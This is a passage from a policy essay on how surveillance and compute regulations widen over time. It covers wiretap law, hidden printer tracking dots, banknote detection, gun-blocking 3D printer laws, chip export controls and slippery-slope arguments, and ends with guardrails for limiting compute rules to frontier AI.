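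The FBI also holds records of this kind, and on February 17, 2026 it noticed abnormal activity on an unclassified system that contained surveillance results, such as lists of numbers that suspects had dialed, and personal information about people under investigation. The intruders had exploited the infrastructure of a vendor, a commercial internet provider, according to the Associated Press' *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activity on system holding sensitive surveillance information* (2026). Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues (2026), in *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network*, cite a source who described the system as one for managing wiretaps and intelligence warrants. The FBI later classed the breach as a "major incident", but only unnamed officials have attributed it to China, as Thomas (2026) reports in *FBI Warns Congress*.

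This breach is weak evidence against CALEA, because the FBI would keep such records however it obtained them. It is more relevant to the record of chips and their users that the Chip Security Act would let Commerce keep. Location checks themselves would expose less to an intruder than Vodafone's switches did, because they don't copy the owner's data. A rule requiring chips to report which programs they run would be closer to the Greek case.

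### A wiretap law used for cybersecurity

After Salt Typhoon, the FCC tried to use CALEA to protect the networks. The act requires a carrier to ensure that any interception "effected within its switching premises" happens only with lawful authorization. On January 15, 2025, five days before President Trump took office, the FCC ruled that this obliged carriers to keep out everyone without authorization, including foreign hackers. It added that carriers would be unlikely to meet that duty without basic precautions across the whole company, such as strong passwords and prompt repair of known flaws. It also proposed requiring carriers and many other businesses, including broadcasters and cable systems, to write cybersecurity plans.

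This was reuse in the sense used earlier, since the FCC was turning a law that gives police access into one about keeping others out. The aim was reasonable, and the act already required carriers to protect their wiretap systems, but extending that duty to a carrier's entire business was doubtful.

The FCC, with a new majority, reversed the ruling by two votes to one on November 20, 2025. It found that the provision concerned only the switching premises, and that "interception" means capturing a communication as it travels, whereas passwords and repairs also protect stored data. It also concluded that it can enforce CALEA only through rules made after public comment, a step the January ruling had skipped. Chairman Brendan Carr preferred voluntary agreements, under which carriers had already promised faster repairs and more sharing of threat information.

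Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented. In her *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025), she read the same provision as imposing a cybersecurity duty and called the voluntary agreements "handshake agreements without teeth". She had proposed strengthening the ruling through public comment instead, but the majority declined.

In the 2005 fight over the act's meaning, the head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center was among the lawyers challenging the broad reading of CALEA in court. In 2025 the center defended a broad reading against trade associations that wanted to get rid of the January ruling. Both positions favor privacy, so they are consistent as policy, but they show how much views of a statute's limits can depend on what the agency wants to do with it.

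The January 2025 ruling lasted ten months, while the 2005 order is still in force. The 2005 order relied on a clause that expressly let the FCC add services, and the agency answered its critics before issuing it. The 2025 ruling had neither advantage, and a change in the FCC's majority was enough to undo it.

Carriers' promises have been hard to check since then. Broadband Breakfast's *Cantwell Says AT&T, Verizon Blocked Salt Typhoon Inquiry* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell complained in February 2026 that the two companies had refused to release outside reviews of their security. In September, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill to set up voluntary best practices and an optional certificate, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*.

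On October 29, 2026, the FCC returned to mandatory cybersecurity rules for some carriers. It voted to require companies authorized to provide international service to certify that they meet "baseline" cybersecurity requirements, according to Legal 500's *FCC To Implement Sweeping Changes To International Section 214 Framework* (2026), which relied on a draft of the order. The FCC is imposing this requirement under its power to authorize international carriers, not the wiretap law.

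## Hidden tracking and anti-counterfeiting features in printers

The FCC extended wiretap law to broadband through a petition, a public comment period and a court case. In the 1990s, central banks and printer makers skipped these steps and agreed in private to build two features that no statute required into ordinary products. One makes many color laser printers and copiers print a hidden code on every page to identify the machine. The other stops copiers, scanners and image-editing programs from reproducing banknotes.

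### What the dots encode

The code usually consists of yellow dots less than a millimeter across, which are hard to see on white paper. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* explains the version in Xerox's DocuColor printers. These printers repeat a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows over the whole page. The top row and the left column are used only to catch reading errors. In each of the other 14 columns, the seven remaining positions are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the values of the printed dots add up to a number.

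Each column encodes two digits of the serial number, so 00654321 becomes 00, 65, 43 and 21. The column for 65 has dots in the places worth 64 and 1. Other columns encode the date and time of printing.

The dots don't identify the printer's owner. To find the owner, investigators need the manufacturer's help or have to trace the printer from dealer to dealer, as the Dutch police did, according to EDRi's *Secret code added to most colour prints* (2004). Unlike an AI chip that responds to a location check, a printer transmits nothing, so the code helps only someone who has the page.

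### Who asked for the tracing system

In January 1993 the central banks of the Group of Ten, a group of rich countries, set up SSG-2 to stop counterfeiting with color copiers and scanners. Its chairman reported to Alan Greenspan, head of the Federal Reserve, in July 1995. Armand (1995) wrote that the association of Japanese copier makers, whose members built all the world's color copiers, had "voluntarily developed" a tracing system that was already in use.

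By 1998, some 23 countries had software that read the code and identified the manufacturer, which then identified the machine, according to *Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a history based on government documents. The group noted that the manufacturers did this at no extra cost, according to *Agenda/Summary for Plenary Meeting* (Stone, 1998), a US Bureau of Engraving and Printing fax. Minutes that the Bank for International Settlements (1998) sent to the members included a reminder to report any manufacturer that was a problem.

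Calling the manufacturers' cooperation voluntary needs some qualification. Armand also wrote to Greenspan that countries might someday need laws against importing copiers and scanners without adequate safeguards, and that his committee had asked experts to look into it. Manufacturers that depended on exports had good reason to avoid such laws. But they could still refuse a request. The central banks also wanted copiers to detect special fibers in banknote paper, and the Japanese makers rejected the first version of that system. The tracing system was already working before Armand mentioned possible legislation, so his letter is not evidence that the threat led to it.

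The sources differ on the American role. According to an EFF paper, manufacturers developed the marks at the request of the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting. Armand credited the manufacturers and did not mention the agency. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* reports that the Secret Service admitted to a deal with selected manufacturers.

### How much is on record

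Most of this information comes from records that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing released in December 2008, after EFF sent requests to ten federal agencies. The *List of Documents Produced to EFF FOIA Request* has 25 entries, none of which is a signed agreement on tracing. About half the entries date from 2004 and mostly concern press questions about banknote detection.

EFF later wrote that the documents "suggested" a secret agreement covering all major makers of color laser printers, but that it did not know whether this was true. Its own tests are consistent with a broad but incomplete arrangement. EFF's *list of printers which do or do not display tracking dots* records dots on nearly every Canon and Epson model and on none of the 18 models from Oki and Samsung. In 2017 EFF warned that all recent color laser printers, even those without yellow dots, probably print some kind of tracking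 mark. It knew of no deliberate serial-number codes in the output of other kinds of printer, such as inkjets.

Dave_Minsky's post on the technology site Slashdot, *FOIA Request Shows Which Printer Companies Cooperated With US Government*, reports that the Secret Service later released the names of cooperating companies. Those names would be better evidence than EFF's tests, but they would still not show what the companies had promised.

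### How the public found out

In 2004 German privacy campaigners gave Canon a mocking "Big Brother Award" for secretly marking its customers' pages. The Dutch police then admitted using the marks. The Dutch economics minister told parliament that manufacturers should inform their customers but did not require them to, according to EDRi's *EFF research into hidden codes colour prints*.

That November a Secret Service specialist, quoted by EFF, told the magazine PC World that investigators gained information from the marks only in the case of "a criminal act". The magazine took this to mean counterfeiting, though the phrase covers any crime.

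The public already knew about the serial numbers. In October 2005 EFF announced that it had decoded the DocuColor dots by comparing test pages from its supporters, and that the dots also recorded when a page was printed. In an office where fifty people share a printer, the time may be more useful than the serial number for identifying who printed a page. BetaNews' *EFF* (2005) reported this on October 18. Xerox had said that only the Secret Service could read the code, but EFF's guide allowed anyone with a magnifying glass to read it.

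*Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (Richter, Escher and colleagues, 2018), from the Technical University of Dresden, is the largest published survey of printer tracking dots. It covers 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers. The researchers found four pattern formats, according to Sophos News (2018), and released a program that reads them. Some of the samples came from a German research center that had studied the dots in 2005, as TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018) notes, so the survey is a poor guide to printers on sale in 2018.

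### Machines that refuse money

Banknote detection began with a "common mark" that central banks print on their notes and copiers detect. The mark can be a visible seal or part of the background. Omron, a Japanese electronics company, developed the system, and the copier makers signed a memorandum promising to put detectors in all lines of color laser copiers that started production after January 1, 1997. Countries outside the central banks' group could license a second mark for a fee, and eight had done so by 1998. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, worked out that a pattern of small circles on euro notes made a copier reject them.

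Computers needed a different method, so Digimarc, an American company, adapted the digital watermarks that photographers use to protect their copyright. Software could then recognize a scanned banknote from faint changes in its design. The Group of Ten governors authorized the work on computers in May 2000 and asked the industry to adopt the result, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Press release by the Chairman of the Governors* (2000).

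The public learned of this system from users of Adobe's Photoshop CS, who complained in early 2004 that the program would not open images of money. *Cat's out of the bag* (Foster, 2004), an email chain that a Federal Reserve official passed on, includes a note in which Adobe's Kevin Connor asks the Bank of Canada to approve his reply to the complaints. In the draft, he conceded that the program would block people from scanning their own banknotes even for legal purposes. They could ask their central bank for images that would open.

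In the United States, a color picture of a banknote is legal if it is one-sided and much larger or smaller than a real note. Photoshop therefore blocked some lawful uses from the first day. This is overreach in the sense used earlier, but a mild case, because few people needed pictures of money and those who did had another way to get them.

In a draft statement from the same week, Foster (2004) wrote that all the major inkjet suppliers were cooperating voluntarily and had agreed not to release details. A computer user soon found signs of the system in the driver for an HP photo printer, and HP appears to have shipped such software since at least the summer of 2002.

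The feature spread from copiers to scanners, inkjet printers and image editors, but its purpose stayed the same. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), which runs it, now has 36 members. CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the system was made solely to prevent unauthorized copying of banknotes and does not track users. In 2022 Digimarc extended its contract to the end of 2029 (Digimarc, 2022).

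The design helps explain why the purpose never widened. The detector responds to a mark, so it can block only documents that carry it. The 1998 minutes mention one other use, interfering with internet searches, but nothing in the released documents suggests anyone pursued it.

### Whether tracing spread to other documents

Printers that add tracking dots put them on every color page, whether it is a forged banknote or a pamphlet. Lee Tien, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), worried in 2005 that governments would use the dots to find dissenters. The Secret Service said it read the codes only in counterfeiting cases, but EFF pointed out that no law limited it to that use.

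The best evidence that use of the marks spread comes from Europol, the EU's police agency, which obtained funding in 2003 for a central service to trace printed pages. By 2007 it was handling more requests about documents than about forged euros, according to *Tracking dots in printers*, which calls this a typical case of surveillance expanding within institutions. That may be right, but the history does not specify which documents the requests concerned. If they were mostly forged passports and certificates, police were still using the system against forgery. EFF's own paper describes the American marks as a measure against counterfeit government documents as well as money.

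The most frequently cited case is weaker. In 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency, sent a secret report on Russian interference in the 2016 election to The Intercept, a news site. After the site published scans of the report, the security firm Errata Security showed that the scans contained dots encoding the printer's serial number and the time of printing. Many people concluded that investigators had used the dots to identify her.

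The FBI's sworn account does not mention the tracking dots. It says the agency noticed creases in the copy it had seen, which suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out. The agency's records showed that six people had printed the report, and one of them, Winner, had emailed the news site from her work computer. Investigators could also have used the dots, which Sophos News says "may have been one of many clues". But an employer that logs every print job hardly needs them. The dots matter more to a source whose employer keeps no logs, and since 2005 anyone trying to identify a source has been able to read them without government help.

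### Gun-blocking 3D printers

American states are now debating a similar idea in public, and three passed laws in 2026. People use cheap 3D printers, which build solid objects from digital designs, to make gun parts without serial numbers. The gun control group Everytown for Gun Safety says police recoveries of 3D-printed guns in 20 cities have risen by nearly 1,000% in five years (Thubron, *California passes bill requiring gun-blocking software in 3D printers*).

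| State | Whom it regulates | Main rule | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Printer sellers, and people who make guns or share designs | Printers must include technology to prevent the production of illegal guns; unlawfully possessing or sharing gun blueprints is a crime | The printer rule waits for state standards |
| California | Makers of new printers | The printer must check each file and refuse to make guns or parts that convert them to automatic fire | Possibly never |
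| Colorado | People who make guns | Knowingly 3D-printing a potentially working gun or component is a crime | Not a rule about printers |

New York acted first, on May 27, with a law in its state budget. The Associated Press' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind. A task force will recommend the standards that printers must meet, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*.

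The version of California's AB 2047 that passed the state Assembly, by 58 votes to 19, was much stricter than the final law. It would have required manufacturers to certify every model and banned uncertified models from March 2029, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026) describes the law that Governor Newsom signed on September 26. Under it, the state's Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM International, a private standards organization, has published a standard for gun-blocking technology. If it has, the department must decide whether the standard shows that the technology is feasible. It then has up to two years to issue requirements, and the sales ban begins a year after that.

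A standard published just before July 1, 2029, when the department's duty to check ends, could lead to a ban in 2032 or later. Without a standard, there may be no ban. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* that existing machines are exempt.

The final law is broader in one respect. Earlier versions exempted printers sold only to industrial users such as aerospace and biomedical companies, but legislators removed that exemption. Manufacturers whose factory machines were exempt in spring may now have to add the blocking technology.

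Critics doubt that the technology can work. A tube, a spring housing or a bracket may look much like a gun part, so a printer will sometimes refuse ordinary jobs. Banknote detection largely avoids this problem because central banks add a mark for the machine to find, but people who design illegal guns won't mark their files. EFF calls the proposal "censorware" and warns that it could lock owners into the manufacturer's software, threaten the free programs that run many hobby printers, and push manufacturers to inspect customers' files on remote servers. David Tobin, who runs a community manufacturing group, objects that making these guns is already illegal and that the rules would burden everyone who owns a printer.

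Colorado's legislators took a position close to Tobin's. Their bill initially raised fears that people could be prosecuted for possessing design files with intent to make or distribute guns, but the enacted version focuses on people who print the guns.

Because the process was open, critics could attack the text before it took effect, which printer customers in the 1990s never could. The process did not settle whether gun detection is possible, and California has left that question to ASTM. Printer makers can join ASTM's committees, so the companies that would have to install the technology can influence whether the requirement ever begins.

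## How rules widened or narrowed, and when a slippery-slope argument is sound

The table compares the compute rules of 2022 to 2026 and cases with a longer record. It uses the four ways of widening described earlier: extension, when someone rewrites a rule or adds to it; drift, when technology passes an unchanged limit; reinterpretation; and reuse for another purpose. It omits the state laws on gun-blocking 3D printers, which are too new to show whether such rules spread, and proposals to register GPUs, which no government has adopted.

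| Measure | First covered | Came to cover | Way of widening | Who decided | New statute needed? | What narrowed it later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls, 2022–2023 | Fast chips with fast links, for China | Smaller and slower-linked chips, top gaming cards, 43 countries | Extension | BIS | No | Case-by-case review of the H200 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Chips for listed countries | Chips for all countries, closed model weights | Extension | BIS | No | A new administration refused to enforce it |
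| Rented computing, 2026 | Chips shipped to Chinese firms | Chips abroad that Chinese firms rent | Reinterpretation and extension | BIS, the Treasury, the National Security Council | No, though BIS had lobbied for one | Nothing yet |
| Affiliates Rule, 2025 | Listed firms | Firms they own by half or more | Extension | BIS | No | A trade truce with China |
| Nvidia's tracking tool, 2025–2026 | Customers who chose it | Foreign firms that rent out AI computing | Extension and reuse | Nvidia | No | Nothing yet |
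| Fast computers, 1990s | Powerful servers | Home computers | Drift | Nobody; Congress had frozen the limit | No | Presidents raised the limits |
| Encryption exports | Mostly military products | Browsers, email programs, code posted online | Drift, reinterpretation, reuse | State Department, White House | No | Relaxations from 1996 to 2000 |
| Wiretap law, 2005 | Telephone companies | Broadband, internet calls linked to the phone network | Extension | FCC | No | Nothing |
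| Printer tracing | Forged banknotes | Other documents | Reuse | Police | No | Nothing |
| Banknote detection | Color copiers | Scanners, inkjet printers, image editors | Extension | Central banks and manufacturers | No | Nothing |
| Chip Security Act, 2025–2026 | Gaming cards and AI chips | Data center products only | None; it narrowed | Congress | Yes; it had not passed by early December 2026 | Amendment before passage |
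| State training thresholds, 2024–2026 | Developers of the largest models | Mainly firms with over $500 million in revenue | None; drafts narrowed | State legislatures | Yes | Amendments before passage |

None of the ten measures that widened needed a new statute. Agencies used powers they already had, Nvidia used its contracts, and home computers became fast enough to exceed an existing limit. Attempts to widen rules by statute succeeded less often. A House committee's 1997 plan for domestic encryption never reached the floor, and the White House never sent Congress the wiretap bill that the FBI wanted. But Congress did tighten the controls on fast computers in 1997, so having to pass a statute slows widening but doesn't prevent it.

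Five of the ten measures were later narrowed, and all five were export controls. Export controls cost American companies sales, so they have a reason to keep lobbying after a rule takes effect. The Affiliates Rule only partly fits this explanation, because the government gave it up in a trade bargain. Wiretap duties and printer dots lasted longer. The FCC applied the wiretap duties to every broadband provider, so none lost customers to an exempt rival, and printer makers added the dots at no extra cost. Two of the ten measures are only weeks old, so they don't count either way.

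The measures also differ in how they reached ordinary people. Export controls covered the Power Mac G4, the web browser and the RTX 4090 because of what these products could do, although no official had set out to regulate home users.

### What makes a later step more likely

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave the standard account of slippery-slope arguments in 1985. Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, quote his definition, in which the critic accepts that the first step looks harmless and differs from the later "danger case", but claims that allowing it will lead to the danger case or make it more likely. Pointing out that a line exists between the two cases doesn't answer this argument, because, as Volokh (2003) puts it in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, what matters is whether other voters, judges and legislators will draw the line in the same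 place.

**Lower costs.** Volokh's example is a city that considers putting cameras on street lamps. Suppose that 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. Of the voters who favor cameras of either kind, 30% think they cost too much. If the city proposes simple cameras, the vote in favor is

(20% + 60%) × 0.7 = 56%

A proposal to install cameras with face recognition from the start would get only 42% of the vote (60% × 0.7). But once the cameras are up, the cost objection disappears and face recognition passes with 60%. Nobody has changed their mind about privacy, yet the voters who wanted only simple cameras helped produce the result they like least. The first step can also make the next one easier by giving the government information, experience or legal power. Volokh thinks a gun register could lead to confiscation in this way,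 because police would know which homes to search.

Printer tracing fits this mechanism best. Once the dots were on every page, the police could use them to investigate something other than counterfeiting with very little extra effort.

**Evasion.** A rule can also create the problem that the next rule addresses. In Rizzo and Whitman's example, a price ceiling on milk leads farmers to produce less, and consumers then vote for price controls on what farmers buy. Volokh adds that some people who would have opposed a strict rule at first will support it once they see others flout a weak one. US chip controls closely match this pattern. Banning chip sales to Chinese companies made it profitable to rent them chips in Malaysia, and BIS then restricted renting.

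**Equal treatment and simplicity.** Some people would rather have no rule, or a broad one, than a rule that treats similar cases differently. Others give up a fine distinction because it is too hard to apply. Both motives shaped the FCC's wiretap order, which covered all broadband providers partly so that none would have an advantage, and dropped the distinction between managed and non-managed calling services as unworkable.

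People tolerate small changes to a rule because they have little time for policy, and reporters lose interest by the sixth or seventh step of a long series. Volokh notes that supporters can then promote an extension as a way to close a loophole. BIS justified its October 2023 revision, which extended the controls to the RTX 4090, partly as a way to "close loopholes", in a passage that Mondaq quotes. The revision only partially fits this pattern, because Nvidia, its investors and the computer press all noticed it.

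**Changed attitudes.** People often assume that whatever the law allows must be proper. Volokh's example is the debate over internet surveillance after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Both sides compared the new powers with the recording of dialed phone numbers, which the Supreme Court had approved 22 years earlier, and few asked whether that decision had been right. The Affiliates Rule is the nearest match among the compute rules. It brought export controls into line with the Treasury's existing 50% test, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). The Treasury's test probably made the step look normal, but there is no direct evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

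**Political power and momentum.** A first step may strengthen a group that wants the second. It may also make a movement look like a winner, so that legislators become reluctant to oppose it. No case clearly fits either mechanism. But American cloud companies can ship chips to Malaysia without the license that their local competitors need, so they have a new interest in keeping that rule and could lobby to extend it to more countries.

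A rule with vague boundaries can widen through a series of similar cases. Rizzo and Whitman imagine cases on a scale from 0 to 1, where a judge treats two cases as alike if they are less than 0.1 apart. A decision at 0.95 supports one at 0.9, then one at 0.85, and eventually one at 0.1, although the first and last cases have little in common. The FCC reasoned somewhat like this when it decided that "switching" included internet routers and that broadband replaced part of a telephone line, though it took one large step instead of many small ones.

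An exact threshold stops a rule from widening until someone asks why the number is not slightly lower. BIS has so far kept its threshold at 4,800 TPP, and it has let Nvidia sell the RTX 4090D in China even though the card is only about 2% below that number. But when Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the speed limits, the government added a requirement based on memory bandwidth.

Exceptions can pile up in the same way, so a slippery slope can also lead toward less regulation. Rizzo and Whitman describe judges who feel sympathy for one party and find it easier to bend a rule when earlier judges have already done so. Encryption controls loosened in a roughly similar pattern. Officials eased export rules for bank machines, then for banks, insurers and online shops, and finally for nearly all retail products.

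### Function creep

Scholars of surveillance use the term function creep for the spread of a data system beyond its original use. Koops, a legal scholar, defines it in *The concept of function creep* (2021) as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". In his account, a system that seems to grow gradually has at some point become a different kind of system, and the public should debate that change.

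An essay from the AI Now Institute objects that definitions like this one make function creep sound exceptional. It argues that people should expect function creep because algorithmic systems are easy to turn to new uses.

Nvidia's tracking tool fits both accounts. Its purpose changed along with its scale when it went from monitoring servers' health to supporting government audits, but the change was hardly imperceptible, since Nvidia announced it. Printer tracing fits Koops's definition better, because the public learned of it years after it began.

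### A test for slippery-slope claims

According to The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, Schauer thought many slippery-slope claims were exaggerated and "deserve to be viewed skeptically". LaFollette, in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, warns that such arguments persuade people even when the details are vague or missing. Volokh similarly thinks critics should explain how the slide would happen rather than just shout "Slippery slope!"

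Five questions help separate a good claim from a vague one:

1. Which mechanism would lead from the first step to the later one?
2. Does the first step make the later one cheaper, and was cost what prevented it?
3. Is there a line between them that officials could defend?
4. Who would gain from crossing it?
5. Who would resist, and what power do they have?

The claim fails if nobody can answer the first question. The answers to the others affect how likely the later step is. Incentives matter because many things the law permits never happen. The Incidental Economist observes that Congress could in theory tax all income at 100% but has no reason to.

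### From export controls to licensed home computers

Some critics fear that chip export controls will lead to a license requirement for owning a computer. BIS's power comes from a statute about exports, so such a requirement would take an act of Congress. Export licenses also don't record who owns computers in the United States, so they lack the ownership records that made the gun register dangerous in Volokh's example. A domestic licensing office could reuse BIS's definitions of fast chips, but this would save it little of the work.

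Evasion is a more plausible mechanism for widening the rules. If smugglers bought chips in Texas and shipped them to China, officials would want sellers to check domestic buyers, much as the 2024 Senate bill would have required major hardware vendors to do. But smuggling large enough to prompt such checks involves racks of data center chips, and checking the buyers of those chips would give officials little reason to license people who own one graphics card.

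The border is also easy to defend, and few people would gain from crossing it. The MIRI researchers who drafted the most restrictive treaty want to avoid monitoring consumer computers. Chip makers and gamers would oppose a licensing requirement, and the main chip bills in Congress now exclude gaming cards. The best precedent for the critics' claim is the 1997 encryption bill, which would have turned an export rule into a domestic one, but it failed.

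This claim is therefore weak, but a narrower one passes the test. If BIS leaves its speed threshold unchanged, more gaming cards will need export licenses or exceptions. Nvidia's second-fastest card could reach the threshold in about two generations without any new decision.

### From location checks abroad to checks at home

The Chip Security Act would require checks on exported chips. Opponents worry that the government would later want the same checks on chips in the United States.

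Here the first step does provide tools for the next one. Nvidia would have written the software, and the landmark servers that time the chips' replies would be running. If Nvidia shipped one version worldwide, the software would already be on American machines. Similarly, software companies once sold weak export encryption at home to avoid making two versions.

In Volokh's example, however, the slippery slope depends on voters who objected to the price. Location checks are already cheap, so cost does not keep them out of American data centers. Uncertainty about whether they work matters more, and a few years of successful use abroad would remove it. Volokh also describes this form of the mechanism, in which a government that learns to run a modest program well wins over people who doubted it could run a larger one.

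The bill's text draws a fairly clear line at the border, though its exemption for domestic chips is weakly worded. Extending the rules to domestic chips would help investigators, since a record that begins in the factory makes diversion easier to trace. It would also help supporters of a worldwide register of AI chips. One of the House bill's sponsors, Bill Foster, wants controls that go further than the bill. Volokh suggests that voters who lack time to study a proposal may reasonably be warier of it when its backers want to go further. Foster's position is therefore a reason for caution about the bill, but it is weak evidence of what Congress as a whole would do.

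Cloud companies, hospitals and government agencies would resist domestic checks, because a flaw in the software could expose their machines. But if the checks cost little and all competitors had to run them, companies would have less reason to keep fighting them, as with the FCC's wiretap rule.

This is the strongest of the three claims if "home" means American data centers. It is much weaker for personal computers, which the current text excludes.

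### From large developers to small ones

A training threshold can come to cover small developers over time without any further decision. Rizzo and Whitman's theory concerns one accepted argument leading to another, so it does not apply to this case, where the danger comes from the rule as first written.

A small company can already afford a run of 10^23 operations, the EU's lowest threshold. If computing prices halve every two years, the time until a larger run costs the same is:

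10^25 operations: 2 × log₂(100) ≈ 13 years

10^26 operations: 2 × log₂(1,000) ≈ 20 years

If nobody changed the thresholds, the EU's systemic-risk rules would reach small companies in the late 2030s, and the American state rules would reach them in the 2040s. Both would reach medium-sized companies earlier.

Officials could also speed this up through the evasion mechanism, by covering small models that match large ones. Legislators have resisted this so far. New York dropped its clause on models that learn from larger ones, and California dropped a clause that would have let the Attorney General redefine which developers its law covers.

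The slippery-slope argument is sound for light duties such as registration and incident reports, though the widening it predicts is slow. It is weak for the heavier duties in California and New York, which depend on revenue. In the EU, the Commission can raise or lower the threshold, so the outcome depends on how it uses that power.

### Cases that people remember

The table cannot show how often rules widen. Critics cite Clipper and the Power Mac because something went wrong, and rules that stayed within their limits rarely attract historians or headlines. Suppose that one rule in five widens, and that people remember nine in ten of the rules that widened but only one in ten of the others. The share of remembered rules that widened would then be

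(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%

These figures are invented, but a true rate of 20% could plausibly look like 69%, so ten widenings among a dozen chosen cases are not by themselves a reason for alarm.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because a persuasive slippery-slope argument can prevent the event it predicts, as Rizzo and Whitman point out. If a warning leads legislators to reject a first step, nobody learns whether the later step would have followed. Critics warned that the Chip Security Act would lead to kill switches, and its drafters then removed the study of kill switches from the bill. Counting only the disasters that happened would leave out any effect the warning had.

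Volokh recommends studying cases in which a slide seemed likely but did not happen. Banknote detection is one, since it spread to many kinds of machines but kept its original purpose. It is only one case, though, and it was found among measures that had already attracted attention.

Selected cases are better used to compare the limits within a single law. The replacement clause in the 1994 wiretap act let the FCC add broadband, but the act also excluded messaging by name, and that limit held. Critics remember the act because of broadband, so the messaging limit would be in the sample whether or not it had held. The comparison supports the view that exclusions that name a service hold up better under pressure than functional tests, though it can't show how much better.

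The compute rules are also young. The oldest dates from October 2022, and New York's threshold has not taken effect. Encryption controls existed for decades before they caused problems for many civilians, so it is only weakly reassuring that a particular kind of spread has not occurred in four years.

### The cost of refusing a first step

Even a sound slippery-slope argument may not be a good enough reason to reject a rule. Volokh calls the loss that results when fear of a later step blocks a useful first one the "slippery slope inefficiency." A person who likes the first step and dislikes the later one should refuse the first only if

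increase in the probability of the later step × harm of the later step > benefit of the first step

A slippery-slope argument against a rule depends on how much the rule raises the chance of a worse one later. If a later Congress would be as likely to license home computers whether or not export controls existed, that risk is no reason to oppose the controls. Someone who thinks compulsory tracking of American data centers would do ten times as much harm as tracking exported chips would do good should oppose the Chip Security Act if it raises the chance of domestic tracking by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise accept it. People who agree on that probability may still vote differently because they weigh the harm and the good differently.

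Refusing a narrow rule can also lead to a broader one. Volokh notes that blocking a modest measure may anger the public into demanding a drastic one. The chip controls are a similar case, though public anger was not the cause. BIS had little ability to tell where exported chips were, and in November 2026 it began requiring licenses to ship advanced chips to five countries, with an exemption for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Location checks might have made the license requirement unnecessary, although BIS has not promised to lift it if it gets such checks.

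Volokh suggests a presumption against small steps where people care strongly about the later ones, though a large enough benefit can overcome it. Volokh (2005) follows this advice, taking seriously the claim that same-sex marriage would make legal polygamy more likely, then explaining why he still supports same-sex marriage.

Rejecting a rule need not be permanent either. Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and a year later the state adopted a lighter law that confines its heaviest duties to large companies. Small developers gained from the wait, but the state went a year without any safety rules of its own for frontier models, and nobody can yet say how much that mattered.

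## Ways to keep compute rules confined to frontier AI

Governor Newsom spared small developers by vetoing a bill, but legislators can also spare them by writing limits into a rule. Sastry and colleagues propose five such limits, which they call guardrails, for rules on computing power. They offer the guardrails as heuristics rather than tested designs.

The main guardrail is to leave small-scale AI compute and all non-AI compute out of the rules. Sastry and colleagues claim this would avoid some of the privacy threats and concentration of power that critics fear. They think inspectors could tell a frontier cluster from other computers with little intrusion, since almost no consumer can afford one. They acknowledge that people might one day train worrying models on linked gaming cards. In that case, they expect governments to rely more on other tools, and they do not propose extending compute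 rules to the cards.

The other four concern how governments use the rules. Regulators should protect privacy, for example by checking only customers who buy large amounts of computing directly, and by using data that cloud companies already have, such as chip-hours. Sastry and colleagues claim that future technology could greatly reduce the room for surveillance if it lets a regulator learn only whether a computation complied. They would use compute controls only against harms too large to compensate afterward, since fines and taxes can deal with smaller ones. They want agencies to review thresholds at least once a year, because a threshold can become too loose as well as too strict. Finally, they want legal limits, in a statute if possible, on whom regulators may control and what information they may demand, along with procedural safeguards such as public comment, court review and consumer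 advocates inside the agency.

### Defining chips by market or by measure

A rule can define the chips it covers by a technical measure, such as TPP, or by the market they serve, as the "designed or marketed" test does. Anyone can check a technical measure, but it applies regardless of who uses the product. A market test lets consumer products get faster without falling under the rule, but buyers can put those products to other uses.

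The older cases support a market test, since the 1990s limits on fast computers and the Munitions List entry for encryption lacked one and both reached home users. BIS combines the market test with a performance test. Its 4,800 TPP ceiling for gaming cards keeps laboratories from freely buying the fastest cards, but it also affects gamers who want them.

BIS has also tried exempting a particular use, as in the remote-access rule's exemption for recommender systems. This requires someone to keep monitoring what the customer runs, whereas an official can judge a product's market once, before sale.

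### Requiring two conditions at once

A rule is narrower if it applies only to those who meet all of its tests, rather than any one of them. California applies its heavier duties only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. Biden's AI order required a computing cluster to be reported only if it had a speed above 10^20 operations per second, had links above 100 gigabits per second, and was in a single data center. A hundred thousand gaming PCs in separate homes would not meet the last condition, even if their combined speed met the first.

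Each condition added to narrow a rule also gives companies another way to avoid it. The 2022 chip rule covered only chips with fast enough links to other chips, so Nvidia sold versions with slower links. When BIS dropped that condition in response, the rule also began to cover the RTX 4090, a gaming card.

Rules based on a company's characteristics are harder to design around, since a firm cannot easily hide $500 million in sales. But a start-up that raises billions from investors before it sells anything would fall below California's revenue threshold. SB 1047 would have covered it because that bill's test was how much a developer spent on training.

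### Thresholds that rise with technology

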